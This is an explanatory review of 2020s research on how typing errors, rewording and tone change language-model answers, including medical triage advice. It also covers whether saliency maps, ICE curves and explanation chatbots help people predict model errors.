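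### How a typing error changes the tokens

The software that splits text into tokens works from a fixed list of pieces. Common words are usually on the list whole, but a misspelt word usually isn't, so the software splits it into shorter pieces. The model then receives different vectors, and often more of them. The sequences for "melted" and "meltde" can therefore have little in common, even though a reader can easily tell that "meltde" means "melted".

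In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mistyped a tenth of the words in the prompts, either by changing one letter in each word or by swapping two neighbouring letters. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, solved 84.5% of a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K when the prompts had no added errors, 70.6% when letters were replaced with ones from neighbouring keys, and 56.9% when letters were swapped. Adding "um" and "you know" made the prompts longer but left the words intact, and accuracy was 84.0%.

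This suggests that the harm comes from splitting words rather than from length alone. A closer test compared prompts containing typing errors with harmlessly padded prompts that had the same number of tokens, but the results were less convincing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.2% with keyboard errors and 66.2% with padding, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 500 problems. It scored 68.2% with swapped letters, although the same kind of error had reduced its score to 42.0% in the main experiment. Better evidence comes from 4,160 cases that the models had solved when the prompts had no typing errors. The more a prompt's words were split, the more likely the answer was to become wrong, even after allowing for the number of tokens.

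Splitting words doesn't always do much harm, though. Errors typical of scanned text split words even more than typing errors did, yet Llama 3.3 70B solved 91% of the mathematics problems containing them, compared with 95% of the clean problems and 79% of those with swapped letters. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce pieces that were common in the model's training data, whereas swapped letters produce rarer ones.

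The damage also affects how the model combines information. For each token, a language model computes attention weights, which determine how much information to take from every other token. Pieces of misspelt words received disproportionately large weights. When the researchers gave the models the attention weights from the clean prompt but left the damaged tokens in place, accuracy fell further in three of the four models. Restoring both the weights and the tokens' vectors recovered 45 to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models.

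### When a typing error changes the question

The effect of a typing error depends on which part of the question it changes. Among GSM8K math problems that the models had solved when there were no typing errors, the answer became wrong in 77% of cases when an error changed a number and in 33% otherwise. Zhu and colleagues then swapped letters either in the sentences needed for the solution, which lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, or in an irrelevant sentence of the same length, which lowered it by 2.5 points. A reader can often guess a damaged word from the rest of the sentence, but a quantity may appear only once.

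But a mistyped number can also change the correct answer. If an error turns 48 apples into 84, a model that correctly solves the problem as written will be marked wrong. Some of the losses on GSM8K therefore come from correct answers to altered questions. Romanou and colleagues avoided this by keeping typing errors out of equations and mathematical expressions.

The problem is less serious in tests with few numbers, but the models still lost accuracy on them. On questions that ask for the most plausible continuation of a text, keyboard errors reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 86.3% to 69.3%.

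### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

A model that writes out its reasoning has a chance to work out what a mistyped word should be, but doing so made little practical difference for Claude Opus 4.5. Romanou and colleagues tested the model on nearly 84,000 questions, using typing errors, missing words and extra spaces. These changes lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without written reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. Reasoning therefore reduced the loss from 2.8 to 2.4 percentage points, a small but statistically detectable difference.

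Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5.4. Keyboard errors lowered its accuracy more when its built-in reasoning was set to high than when reasoning was off.

| Test | Points lost without reasoning | Points lost with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 11 | 19 |
| Everyday physical tasks | 16 | 8 |
| Plausible continuations | 6 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 4 | 9 |
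| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 |

Each row covers only 100 questions, and the second shows the opposite result. On the mistyped questions, the model scored 81.5% without reasoning and 75.8% with it. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, this gap is about twice its standard error, so chance could still explain it. Swapped letters showed the same pattern, lowering the score by 5.0 points without reasoning and 8.7 with it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to GPT-5.4's internal workings.

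The two experiments differ in many ways that could affect the results. One used a prompt that asked Claude to reason, and the other used a reasoning mode built into OpenAI's model. Romanou and colleagues changed more of the text than Zhu and colleagues did, but they protected mathematical expressions, whereas Zhu and colleagues' changes could alter numbers. Romanou and colleagues also left out questions for which the software could not extract an answer. A fair test would give several models the same mistyped questions, with reasoning on and off, and repeat each run.

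The size of the loss in accuracy can also mislead. When Zhu and colleagues asked the older GPT-4o to reason step by step, its score on clean mathematics problems rose from 42% to 90%. On problems with swapped letters, its score rose from 40% to 70%. Reasoning increased the loss from 2 points to 20, but the model still solved far more of the mistyped problems. The same caution doesn't apply to GPT-5.4, because its accuracy on clean questions was nearly the same in both modes.

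The results for newer models are about rewording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of reworded moral questions. Every model gave the same verdict on nine or ten of the pairs, with or without reasoning. With so few pairs, the true rate of matching verdicts could be about 20 points lower. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 reworded questions about what a model would attend to first in a described situation, and ran each one four times. It found no reliable shift in the average choice in four models. As with Gemma-2, individual answers may still have changed even if the average stayed steady.

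### From wording to answer

Typing errors have an obvious effect on tokens, but rewording a question with correctly spelt words can also change the answer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain this with the gradient, as others have done for images. A language model turns a prompt into a list of internal values at each layer. For two prompts with the same meaning,

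change in the log-probability of the correct token ≤ length of the gradient × distance between the two internal states

Here the gradient is with respect to the internal values. Suppose its length is 0.02 and the two states are 70 apart. The log-probability can then change by up to 1.4, which multiplies or divides the probability by about four. A token's probability could rise from 20% to 81% or fall to 5%. As with pictures, a change of the same size in a random direction has far less effect. With 3,000 internal values, it would typically move the probability by about half a percentage point.

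Liu and Chu measured both quantities in models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient was smaller in later layers, but the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 to about 70, so their product rose. Typing errors moved the internal states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then synonyms. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit also tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at one layer, the sensitivity fell, so the distance is at least part of the cause.

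The formula is approximate because it assumes that the output changes in a straight line between the two states, which is doubtful over a distance of 70. Liu and Chu also contrast the growing distances with an image classifier that pulls pictures of the same class together. For the classifier, they scaled every internal state to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The distances of 70 must come from unscaled states, and they could grow simply because the internal values get larger from layer to layer.

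Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked at which combinations of words produce an answer. They mask some of the words, record how the model's score for the correct answer changes, and calculate what each combination contributes beyond its parts. For two words, this is

score with both − score with only the first − score with only the second + score with neither

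In one example, a model switched to a wrong option when "Answers" was changed to "ANSWERS" in a question about which animal does not lay eggs. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Even when the answer stayed the same, 60 to 80% of the important combinations in the examples studied changed sign or changed strongly in size. An answer can therefore stay the same while the contributions behind it change, because those changes happen to balance. This does not mean that the answer is about to change. By this measure, across 50 open models, sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when prompts included worked examples. Sclar and colleagues found that these factors did not eliminate sensitivity, which is consistent with their reducing it.

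### The same answer every time, until the instructions change

People often test a language model by repeating a question, but getting consistent answers is little evidence of how the model would respond to a different wording. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of 127 genes and asked for the 20 most likely to show a real difference between two kinds of tissue. Each model answered ten times at temperature zero, and its ten lists were almost identical.

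Riasat then compared the lists that each model produced for two versions of the request, dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. For lists of 20 genes, the two versions shared 17, 3 and 20 genes respectively.

Riasat presents this as sensitivity to minor changes in wording, but the two requests set different tasks. One asked the models to weigh the size of each gene's effect together with the statistical evidence. The other told them to rank mainly by effect size and use the evidence only to break ties. A model that followed both instructions could correctly produce different lists, so Gemini's low figure isn't necessarily a fault. Claude's perfect figure doesn't necessarily mean its answers were correct, since in a related ranking task every list it returned contained 20 gene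 names that were not in the table. The study shows that a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer, and that repeating a question cannot show how changing the instructions would affect the answer.

### Correcting, averaging and retraining

Zhu and colleagues found that correcting typing errors before the model answers often fails to restore accuracy. With Llama 3.1 8B, a spelling checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors on yes/no questions and 13% on mathematics. When letters were swapped, the checker lowered accuracy on both, because it sometimes replaced a damaged word with the wrong word. Asking the model to correct the prompt reduced accuracy on the yes/no questions from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote the passage the questions were about. No spelling checker can recover a mistyped number, because 84 is as valid as 48. Each test used only 100 questions,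 but the results are a reason not to correct prompts without telling the user.

Finding the best prompt and always using it has limited value, because a wording that helps with one question often hurts with another. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that, across four small and medium-sized models, an average of 54% of the variation on individual examples could not be explained by some wordings being better than others overall.

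Instead of choosing one wording, software can ask a question in several ways and combine the answers, as in Ask Me Anything, an existing method that Sadrieh describes. Suppose a model answers a question correctly under 80% of wordings. The majority answer from five randomly chosen wordings will be right about 94% of the time. But if only 30% of wordings lead to the right answer and the rest lead to the same wrong one, the majority will be right only 16% of the time. Combining answers makes the result steadier but not necessarily correct, and five wordings take about five times as much computing. Software can also show people the separate answers instead of merging them.

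Asking a question several times in the same words and taking the most common answer reduces run-to-run variation, but it doesn't remove the effect of the wording.

The alternative is to train the model on many wordings of each example. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the weights in one model, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest adjustments, finds the direction with the most support for each weight, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three wordings produce adjustments of +3, +2 and −1, ordinary averaging gives 1.3, while averaging only the two positive ones gives 2.5.

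In the two small models, with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, this and a closely related method nearly halved the variation between wordings on individual examples, but the larger of the two lost some accuracy. The advantage disappeared in two models with 8 billion parameters, where training adjusted only a small set of added weights. Simply shuffling many wordings into the training data gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, but did not make individual answers much steadier.

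Another training approach penalizes a model when two wordings of the same example lead to different output probabilities. In Sadrieh's comparison, it was the best method for one 8-billion-parameter model, but for both models of another family it did worse than training on a single wording. Its benefits did not carry over reliably to new kinds of task. After all these kinds of training, the gap between a model's scores on the best and worst wordings was still 34 to 57% of its average score.

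## What happens when the wording of a medical question changes?

People who ask a chatbot about symptoms usually want to know what to do next, such as whether to rest at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether that advice depends on things that should not matter medically, such as a patient's tone or a few typing errors.

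The researchers used 61 invented cancer cases, each with a message from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions specific to one sex. They altered each text in nine ways. In the "colourful" version, for example, a patient with a new rash begins the message with "Oh god". In another, typing errors affected about 3% of characters. Four models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, which is specialised in medicine) answered each version three times. The smaller Llama model then classified each answer by whether it advised the patient to manage at home, to visit a clinician, or to have a test or referral.

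The table shows the results for advice on managing at home, averaged over the four models. The last column covers only the cases with a clinician's judgement.

| Change to the text | Advice changed (points) | Changed to "manage at home" (points) | Wrongly changed to "manage at home" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
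| Gender markers removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

To allow for run-to-run variation, the researchers repeated the unaltered questions, measured how often the advice changed, and subtracted that rate from the rate for the altered questions. For example, if repeating a question changed the advice in 10% of cases and colourful language changed it in 22.9%, the table would show 12.9. The other two kinds of advice changed less often. Typing errors raised the rate of change by 3.1 percentage points for advice about visiting a clinician and 0.9 for advice about tests, and extra spaces raised it by 0.9 and 0.3.

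Most of the changes shifted advice towards less care, although the 1.0 for typing errors could be due to chance. Overall accuracy did not change, because wrong advice to stay at home increased while errors in the other direction decreased. Wrong advice to stay at home is the more serious error for a patient who needs treatment.

### Female patients and other weak points in the data

After extra spaces were added, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. With most of the nine changes, the models also changed their advice about visiting a clinician more often for women, and more often wrongly told them not to go. In several conditions, advice on managing at home changed more often for men, but the models were still more likely to wrongly tell women to stay at home.

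The men and women in these collections had different complaints, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of gender. Swapping only the gender within a case does, and this changed advice on managing at home by 7.8 points. That figure combines swaps in both directions, so it doesn't show which gender received less care.

A second experiment, at temperature zero, was meant to confirm the main result, but the text and table in its report are inconsistent. The text gives the average change in advice after alterations as 24%, on the assumption that advice never changes when the input stays the same. The table lists 24% for the unaltered questions and 24.8% for typing errors. If the table is right, typing errors added less than one percentage point, and colourful language, which had the largest effect in the main experiment, added only 1.5.

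Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style cases, leaving out the two changes of tone. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on average, whether the model read the whole case or questioned a simulated patient. In the conversations, GPT-4 played the patient and answered from the altered case in its own words. The model making the diagnosis may therefore never have seen the capitals and typing errors, so it is hard to explain why its accuracy fell as much as when it read the case directly.

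The study measured advice on written cases, so it can show how often a change of tone would lead to worse advice, but not how often a patient would follow that advice or suffer harm.

### Do doctors change their advice too?

An anxious or dramatic message might reasonably lead a doctor to give different advice. A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), therefore compared five models with ten doctors. Three doctors judged each version of a case, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. The colourful versions were milder than in the earlier study. One patient's message changed only to "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze".

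The doctors' judgements shifted too. Their accuracy on whether a patient needed a test or referral fell from 92.1% on the original cases to 84.5% on the colourful versions, measured against the majority view of the original case. Some of this difference may come from the cases themselves, since only two of the four collections had colourful versions.

The researchers then kept only the cases in which the doctors' majority advice stayed the same. Accuracy on these cases fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma, 3.5 for Llama 3.3, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5 and 14.2 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but selecting cases in which their majority advice stayed the same almost guarantees a change near zero. The models' losses are more informative because they show that the models changed their advice where most doctors saw no reason to.

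In this study, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and altering the text often made this worse, whereas in the 2025 study the changes had led to less care. The two studies used different models and rewrites, and the second asked for yes-or-no answers instead of free text. Together they show that irrelevant changes can alter medical advice, but they don't show a general tendency towards too little care or too much.

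### When people describe the symptoms themselves

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own words. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions drawn from ten invented medical situations and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide what kind of care they needed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

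When the models received the full description directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group, which had no chatbot, than among chatbot users. The two groups did about equally well at choosing care, and 43% of all choices were right.

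Sensitivity to wording can explain only part of the gap between the models and their users. The conversations show where the correct answers were lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full description | Named one during the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

For every model, the rate of naming a relevant condition fell by at least another 31 points between the conversation and the user's final answer. Sensitivity to wording cannot have caused this second drop, because the model had already named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, and the conditions users chose were not much more likely to be relevant.

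Missing information probably caused much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues reviewed 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later. One person with gallstones, for instance, left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. If a model gives different advice when it receives fewer symptoms, it is responding to a different case, even if the user thinks the two descriptions are equivalent.

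This trial comes closer to measuring harm than tests of models alone, because it recorded what people decided to do. However, the participants were not ill, so pain and fear did not influence their decisions. The trial found no sign that people chose worse care with a chatbot than with their usual sources, but it did not find a benefit either.

### Two messages about the same headache

The trial's best-known example is a pair of conversations about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Both users told GPT-4o they had a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, gives the wording. When one user described "a terrible headache", GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in "a dark, quiet room". The other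 user had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o's reply began "Seek immediate medical attention".

Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, told the newspaper that very small words had made very big differences. But the word "suddenly" added medical information that the first user's message lacked, since a severe headache that starts suddenly is a warning sign of this kind of bleed. The first reply was still dangerous, because the symptoms in the first user's message can also indicate meningitis.

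This pair also can't show whether wording or chance caused the different advice, because each user sent their message only once. If GPT-4o recommended emergency care 70% of the time for either message, the two users would still receive different advice 42% of the time. The researchers also chose the pair as an extreme case. The 600 GPT-4o conversations were spread over ten situations, so roughly 60 were about this headache. Those 60 form about 1,770 possible pairs, so some similar messages were likely to get conflicting advice.

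Sending each message many times would show whether the difference was due to chance. Adding only "suddenly" to the first message, and sending that version many times too, would show how much the word matters.

### Checking that a rewording keeps the meaning

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 medical exam questions. Replacing medical terms with synonyms lowered GPT-3.5's share of valid responses from 99.2% to 96.1%, and changing the sentence structure lowered it to 94.2%. The other models showed similar drops. Alkaeed concludes that minor changes in phrasing can produce harmful outputs, which is a much stronger claim than these numbers support.

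The study did not measure how much the output varies when the same question is repeated. Its main scores measure how similar the texts are, which is weak evidence of whether a diagnosis changed. Some of the substitutions also changed the meaning. In one example, the software replaced "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument doctors use for it.

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) used a sounder method. They generated ten rewordings of each of 200 questions. Three language models checked whether each rewording and its original implied each other, and at least two had to agree. Two more models and a clinician then reviewed the remaining rewordings, and 1,761 of the 2,000 passed. The researchers ran 16 small open models and read the probability of each answer option directly, so random token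 choice could not affect the results.

Medical training did not reliably make the models more consistent, and their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 averaged 90% confidence on one set of questions but answered only 40% correctly. The study used exam questions with fixed options, so it cannot show what a patient would do with the answer.

Individual medical answers can also change while the average score stays about the same, as happened on general tests. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed 8 to 23% of the answers.

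### Tests of 2026 models

The main studies of tone and of real users tested models that newer ones have since replaced. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a product OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms.

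In borderline cases, where doctors considered two levels of urgency acceptable, 13.3% of answers shifted when the question included reassurance from family or friends, compared with 3.3% when it did not. Thirty of the 32 shifted answers were still within the acceptable range. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the data could not rule out a difference of up to 14 percentage points in how often Black and white patients received advice that was not urgent enough.

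An apparently irrelevant detail had its clearest effect in the case of a patient who had thought about taking an overdose. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions without laboratory results, but in none of the 16 that included normal results. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each version only once, but chance is very unlikely to produce such a clean split. Normal laboratory results do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so this is a fault, and it could affect real patients. The study did not measure whether it had.

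In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 60 cases. They rewrote each case as a patient might put it, aiming to keep all the facts, and replaced eight rewrites that a doctor found had changed the urgency or content. The table shows how often the models chose an acceptable level of urgency.

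| Wording of the case | One-letter answer required | Free-text answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient-style | 84.4% | 78.7% |

The patient-style wording improved the score by 2.6 points when the models had to choose a letter and lowered it by 1.9 when they answered freely. The form of the answer mattered more, making a difference of 5.7 points with the same patient-style message. On four emergency cases, 21% of one-letter answers and 50% of free-text answers were scored as recommending care that was not urgent enough. But all the free-text answers in that 50% told the patient to be seen the same day, often adding when to go straight to an emergency department, and the scoring recorded this as "within 24–48 hours". A doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, though that sample is too small to show that the advice is safe in general.

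Newer models' answers also vary when the question stays the same. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) put identical health questions to GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT Health more than once and compared the levels of care mentioned in each answer. On average, the overlap was only about 0.70 to 0.74, where 1 means the answers mentioned exactly the same levels.

In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), the models' answers to 15 questions about bird flu kept much the same meaning over 30 identical runs and five reformulations. For 13 of the questions, GPT-5's answers were more consistent across the reformulations than across the identical runs. The questions came from public discussion of the disease, and the reformulations mainly changed how the models were told to reason, so the results do not show how the models would respond to a patient who describes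 the same symptoms differently.

A model's answer can also include questions about details the patient left out. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of free-text answers contained a direct question to the patient, but the test ended before the patient could reply. The researchers propose giving the patient scripted answers and scoring the advice that follows. With the headache cases, such a test could show whether a question about how the pain began comes before any recommendation of a dark room.

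## Can non-experts tell where a model will fail, and do highlighted inputs or examples help them?

People often expect a model to judge as they would, which makes its errors hard to predict. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed volunteers photographs with two possible labels and asked which label ResNet-50, a standard photograph classifier, had chosen. When the classifier had made an error, one label was its wrong answer and the other was the true one. The 76 people who received no explanation predicted 85% of the correct classifications but only 33% of the errors. Guessing at random would have scored about 50% on both. Across all 631 participants, people predicted errors less often when the objects were more familiar.

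People also misjudge language models. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people use a model's right and wrong answers to predict how it will do on other questions. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. According to a summary in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people in that study could use a human's performance on one task to predict that person's performance on another, but did poorly at this for language models. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Someone who easily reads "meltde" as "melted" might therefore expect a language model to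 do so too, though none of these experiments tested that.

People can predict a model's mistakes better when the question draws their attention to failure. In *When will AI misclassify?* (2023), ordinary people accurately predicted which unaltered photographs machines would misread. Asking when a machine will fail implies that it sometimes does, whereas the question in Yang and colleagues' study let people assume it was right. Visible difficulties such as poor light or motion blur may also help, but *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that some mistakes still puzzle people. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's guesses can be no better than chance for patterns generated to fool a network.

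Seeing a model fail at something easy doesn't necessarily put people off using it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), the difficulty of the tasks an AI tool got wrong affected how well people expected it to perform. But the amount they would pay to use the tool did not fall significantly more after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones.

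### Maps and examples

A saliency map marks, usually with colour, the parts of a picture that most affected a model's output. An example-based explanation shows pictures from the training data instead. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether either helps people predict ResNet-50's labels. They divided 160 people into four equal groups, which saw no explanation, only maps, only examples, or both.

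The test used 89 photographs. About a third came from a collection of "natural adversarial" images, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers confidently mislabel but people find easy. Another third were ordinary photographs that the classifier had mislabelled, and the rest it had labelled correctly. For each photograph, software picked four training pictures, two for each possible label, that would lead a simplified copy of the classifier to the same answer as the original with a probability above 80%.

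The table shows how often a typical participant predicted the classifier's label, calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical model.

| Photographs | No explanation | Maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial, misread | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Ordinary, misread | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

Saliency maps helped people predict errors more than examples did, and showing both was no better than showing maps alone. Folke and colleagues report that maps helped about four times as much as examples on natural adversarial images, but their coefficients (1.01 for maps and 0.46 for examples, in log-odds) imply a benefit about twice as large. Even with maps, people did no better than chance on the photographs the classifier had misclassified.

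The improvement comes partly from people doubting the classifier more in general, since they also became less accurate about photographs it had labelled correctly. Yang and colleagues found the same when they showed maps and well-chosen examples together. People foresaw 44% of errors instead of 33%, but only 79% of correct classifications instead of 85%. Their overall score rose from 50% to 55% because the classifier had mislabelled two-thirds of the photographs in the test. If the classifier were right nine times in ten, the same rates would lower the overall score from 80% to 75%. For the maps in Folke and colleagues' study, the same calculation gives an overall score of about 90% with or without the maps. Extra doubt is still useful if missing an error does much more harm than a false alarm.

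The evidence on examples is less consistent. Folke and colleagues found that examples made people worse at recognising correct classifications. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, examples had no significant effect overall, but people recognised correct classifications better with well-chosen examples than with randomly chosen ones.

Both studies used unaltered photographs, so they tested whether people can tell which pictures a classifier gets wrong. They did not test whether people can tell when a small change to a picture would alter the classifier's output.

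### How a saliency map is made

Both studies made their maps with a procedure equivalent to RISE. It makes many copies of a picture, hides random parts of each, and records the classifier's score for the chosen label. A pixel's importance is the average score of the copies in which it is visible. Suppose a picture has only two parts, a bird and a branch. The score for "bird" is 0.9 when both are visible, 0.8 with the bird alone, 0.2 with the branch alone and 0.1 with neither. The bird's importance is then (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and the branch's is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, so the map is brighter over the bird.

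Other methods use the gradient. The simplest colours each pixel according to the size of its entry in the gradient.

Neither kind of map shows how much the input can change before the result changes. The invented lender's gradient is the same for every applicant, so a gradient map would look identical for applicants A and B, although A is just short of approval and B is far above the threshold. The map of a photograph close to a decision boundary can also look much like the map of one far from it. Nor do maps show what the model does with the important parts they highlight.

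*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared showing people a map with showing them no explanation, 55% found a benefit in at least one comparison, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. These figures overlap because one study can report several results. Maps most consistently helped people notice that a classifier relied on the wrong part of a picture. They did not help people predict when a classifier would confuse two similar species of fox, probably because the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong answers.

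Whether saliency maps help also depends on the task. Participants in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) predicted a classifier's output more accurately with maps, though the benefit was limited. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen and Kim asked people to classify pictures themselves with a model's help, and included pictures with adversarial changes. Showing people maps was no more effective than showing them the most similar training pictures. On dog breeds, people using the model with maps did worse than the model alone. A map can therefore help someone notice a model's mistake without helping them find the right answer.

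### Curves for one input at a time

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve comes closer to showing sensitivity. Software takes one person's details, varies a single input while keeping the others fixed, and plots the model's output. On the lender's income curve, applicant A's score reaches the approval threshold at 39,250 euros, 250 euros above A's income. B's score reaches it at 28,750 euros. For the other lender, whose network reacts steeply to income, the curve would rise almost vertically. An ICE curve can show both how close a person is to the threshold and how steeply the output changes there.

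But a curve shows this for only one input. The smallest change that would get A approved alters income, debt and time at the address together, so no single curve shows it. In a neural network, the income curve may also change shape when debt changes, so people can't always add up the effects from separate curves.

### Reading too much into an explanation

An easily understood explanation can still mislead people about things it does not cover. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for predictions of disease risk. For each one, they judged a statement that the explanation could settle and another that it could not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

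A feature importance chart ranked the inputs by their overall effect on the model. It could show that glucose mattered most, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk. Participants correctly interpreted this chart 68% of the time. They scored 85% on a picture of how the result changed as two inputs varied, which directly shows the decision boundary for those inputs. They scored 53% on a counterfactual explanation, which gives a change that would have altered the result, and 50% on the model's formula or decision tree.

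People were much worse at recognising what the explanations left out. They did best with the counterfactual, correctly answering "cannot infer" 39% of the time. The rates for the other three, estimated from the study's statistical model, were roughly 20 to 27%, below the 33% expected from guessing. With the importance chart and the model itself, people who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

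Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how such mistakes arise and whether a chatbot can correct them in *Explanation Navigator*. They trained a small neural network on credit records and presented its output as a score for a higher credit card limit. In interviews, all nine participants, none of whom had formal training in machine learning, used the shape of ICE curves to judge which inputs mattered most to an applicant's current score. One reasoned that the input with the steepest curve must have had the biggest effect.

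The lender example shows why this is wrong. Debt has the steepest curve, but if B's debt equals the average, it doesn't explain why B's score differs from the average. Four of the nine also misread local feature importance, which assigns each input a share of the difference between one applicant's score and the average score. They took a negative contribution to mean that the applicant should increase that input. But above-average debt contributes negatively to the lender's score, and more debt would lower the score further.

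Showing participants several explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes. They often kept relying on the explanation they found easiest and took any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation.

The researchers then tested two chatbots with 316 people. One told users when an explanation could not answer their question and why. The other did the same and also gave them an explanation that could. Participants with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, and then took a test on two new applicants without the chatbot. The table shows how often people recognised that the explanation could not answer a question.

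| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot that stated the limits | Chatbot that also gave another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curve | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The chatbots did more than teach people to answer "cannot tell", which alone should have lowered accuracy on answerable questions. With the fuller chatbot, that accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.4% for feature importance and by 13.4 percentage points for ICE curves.

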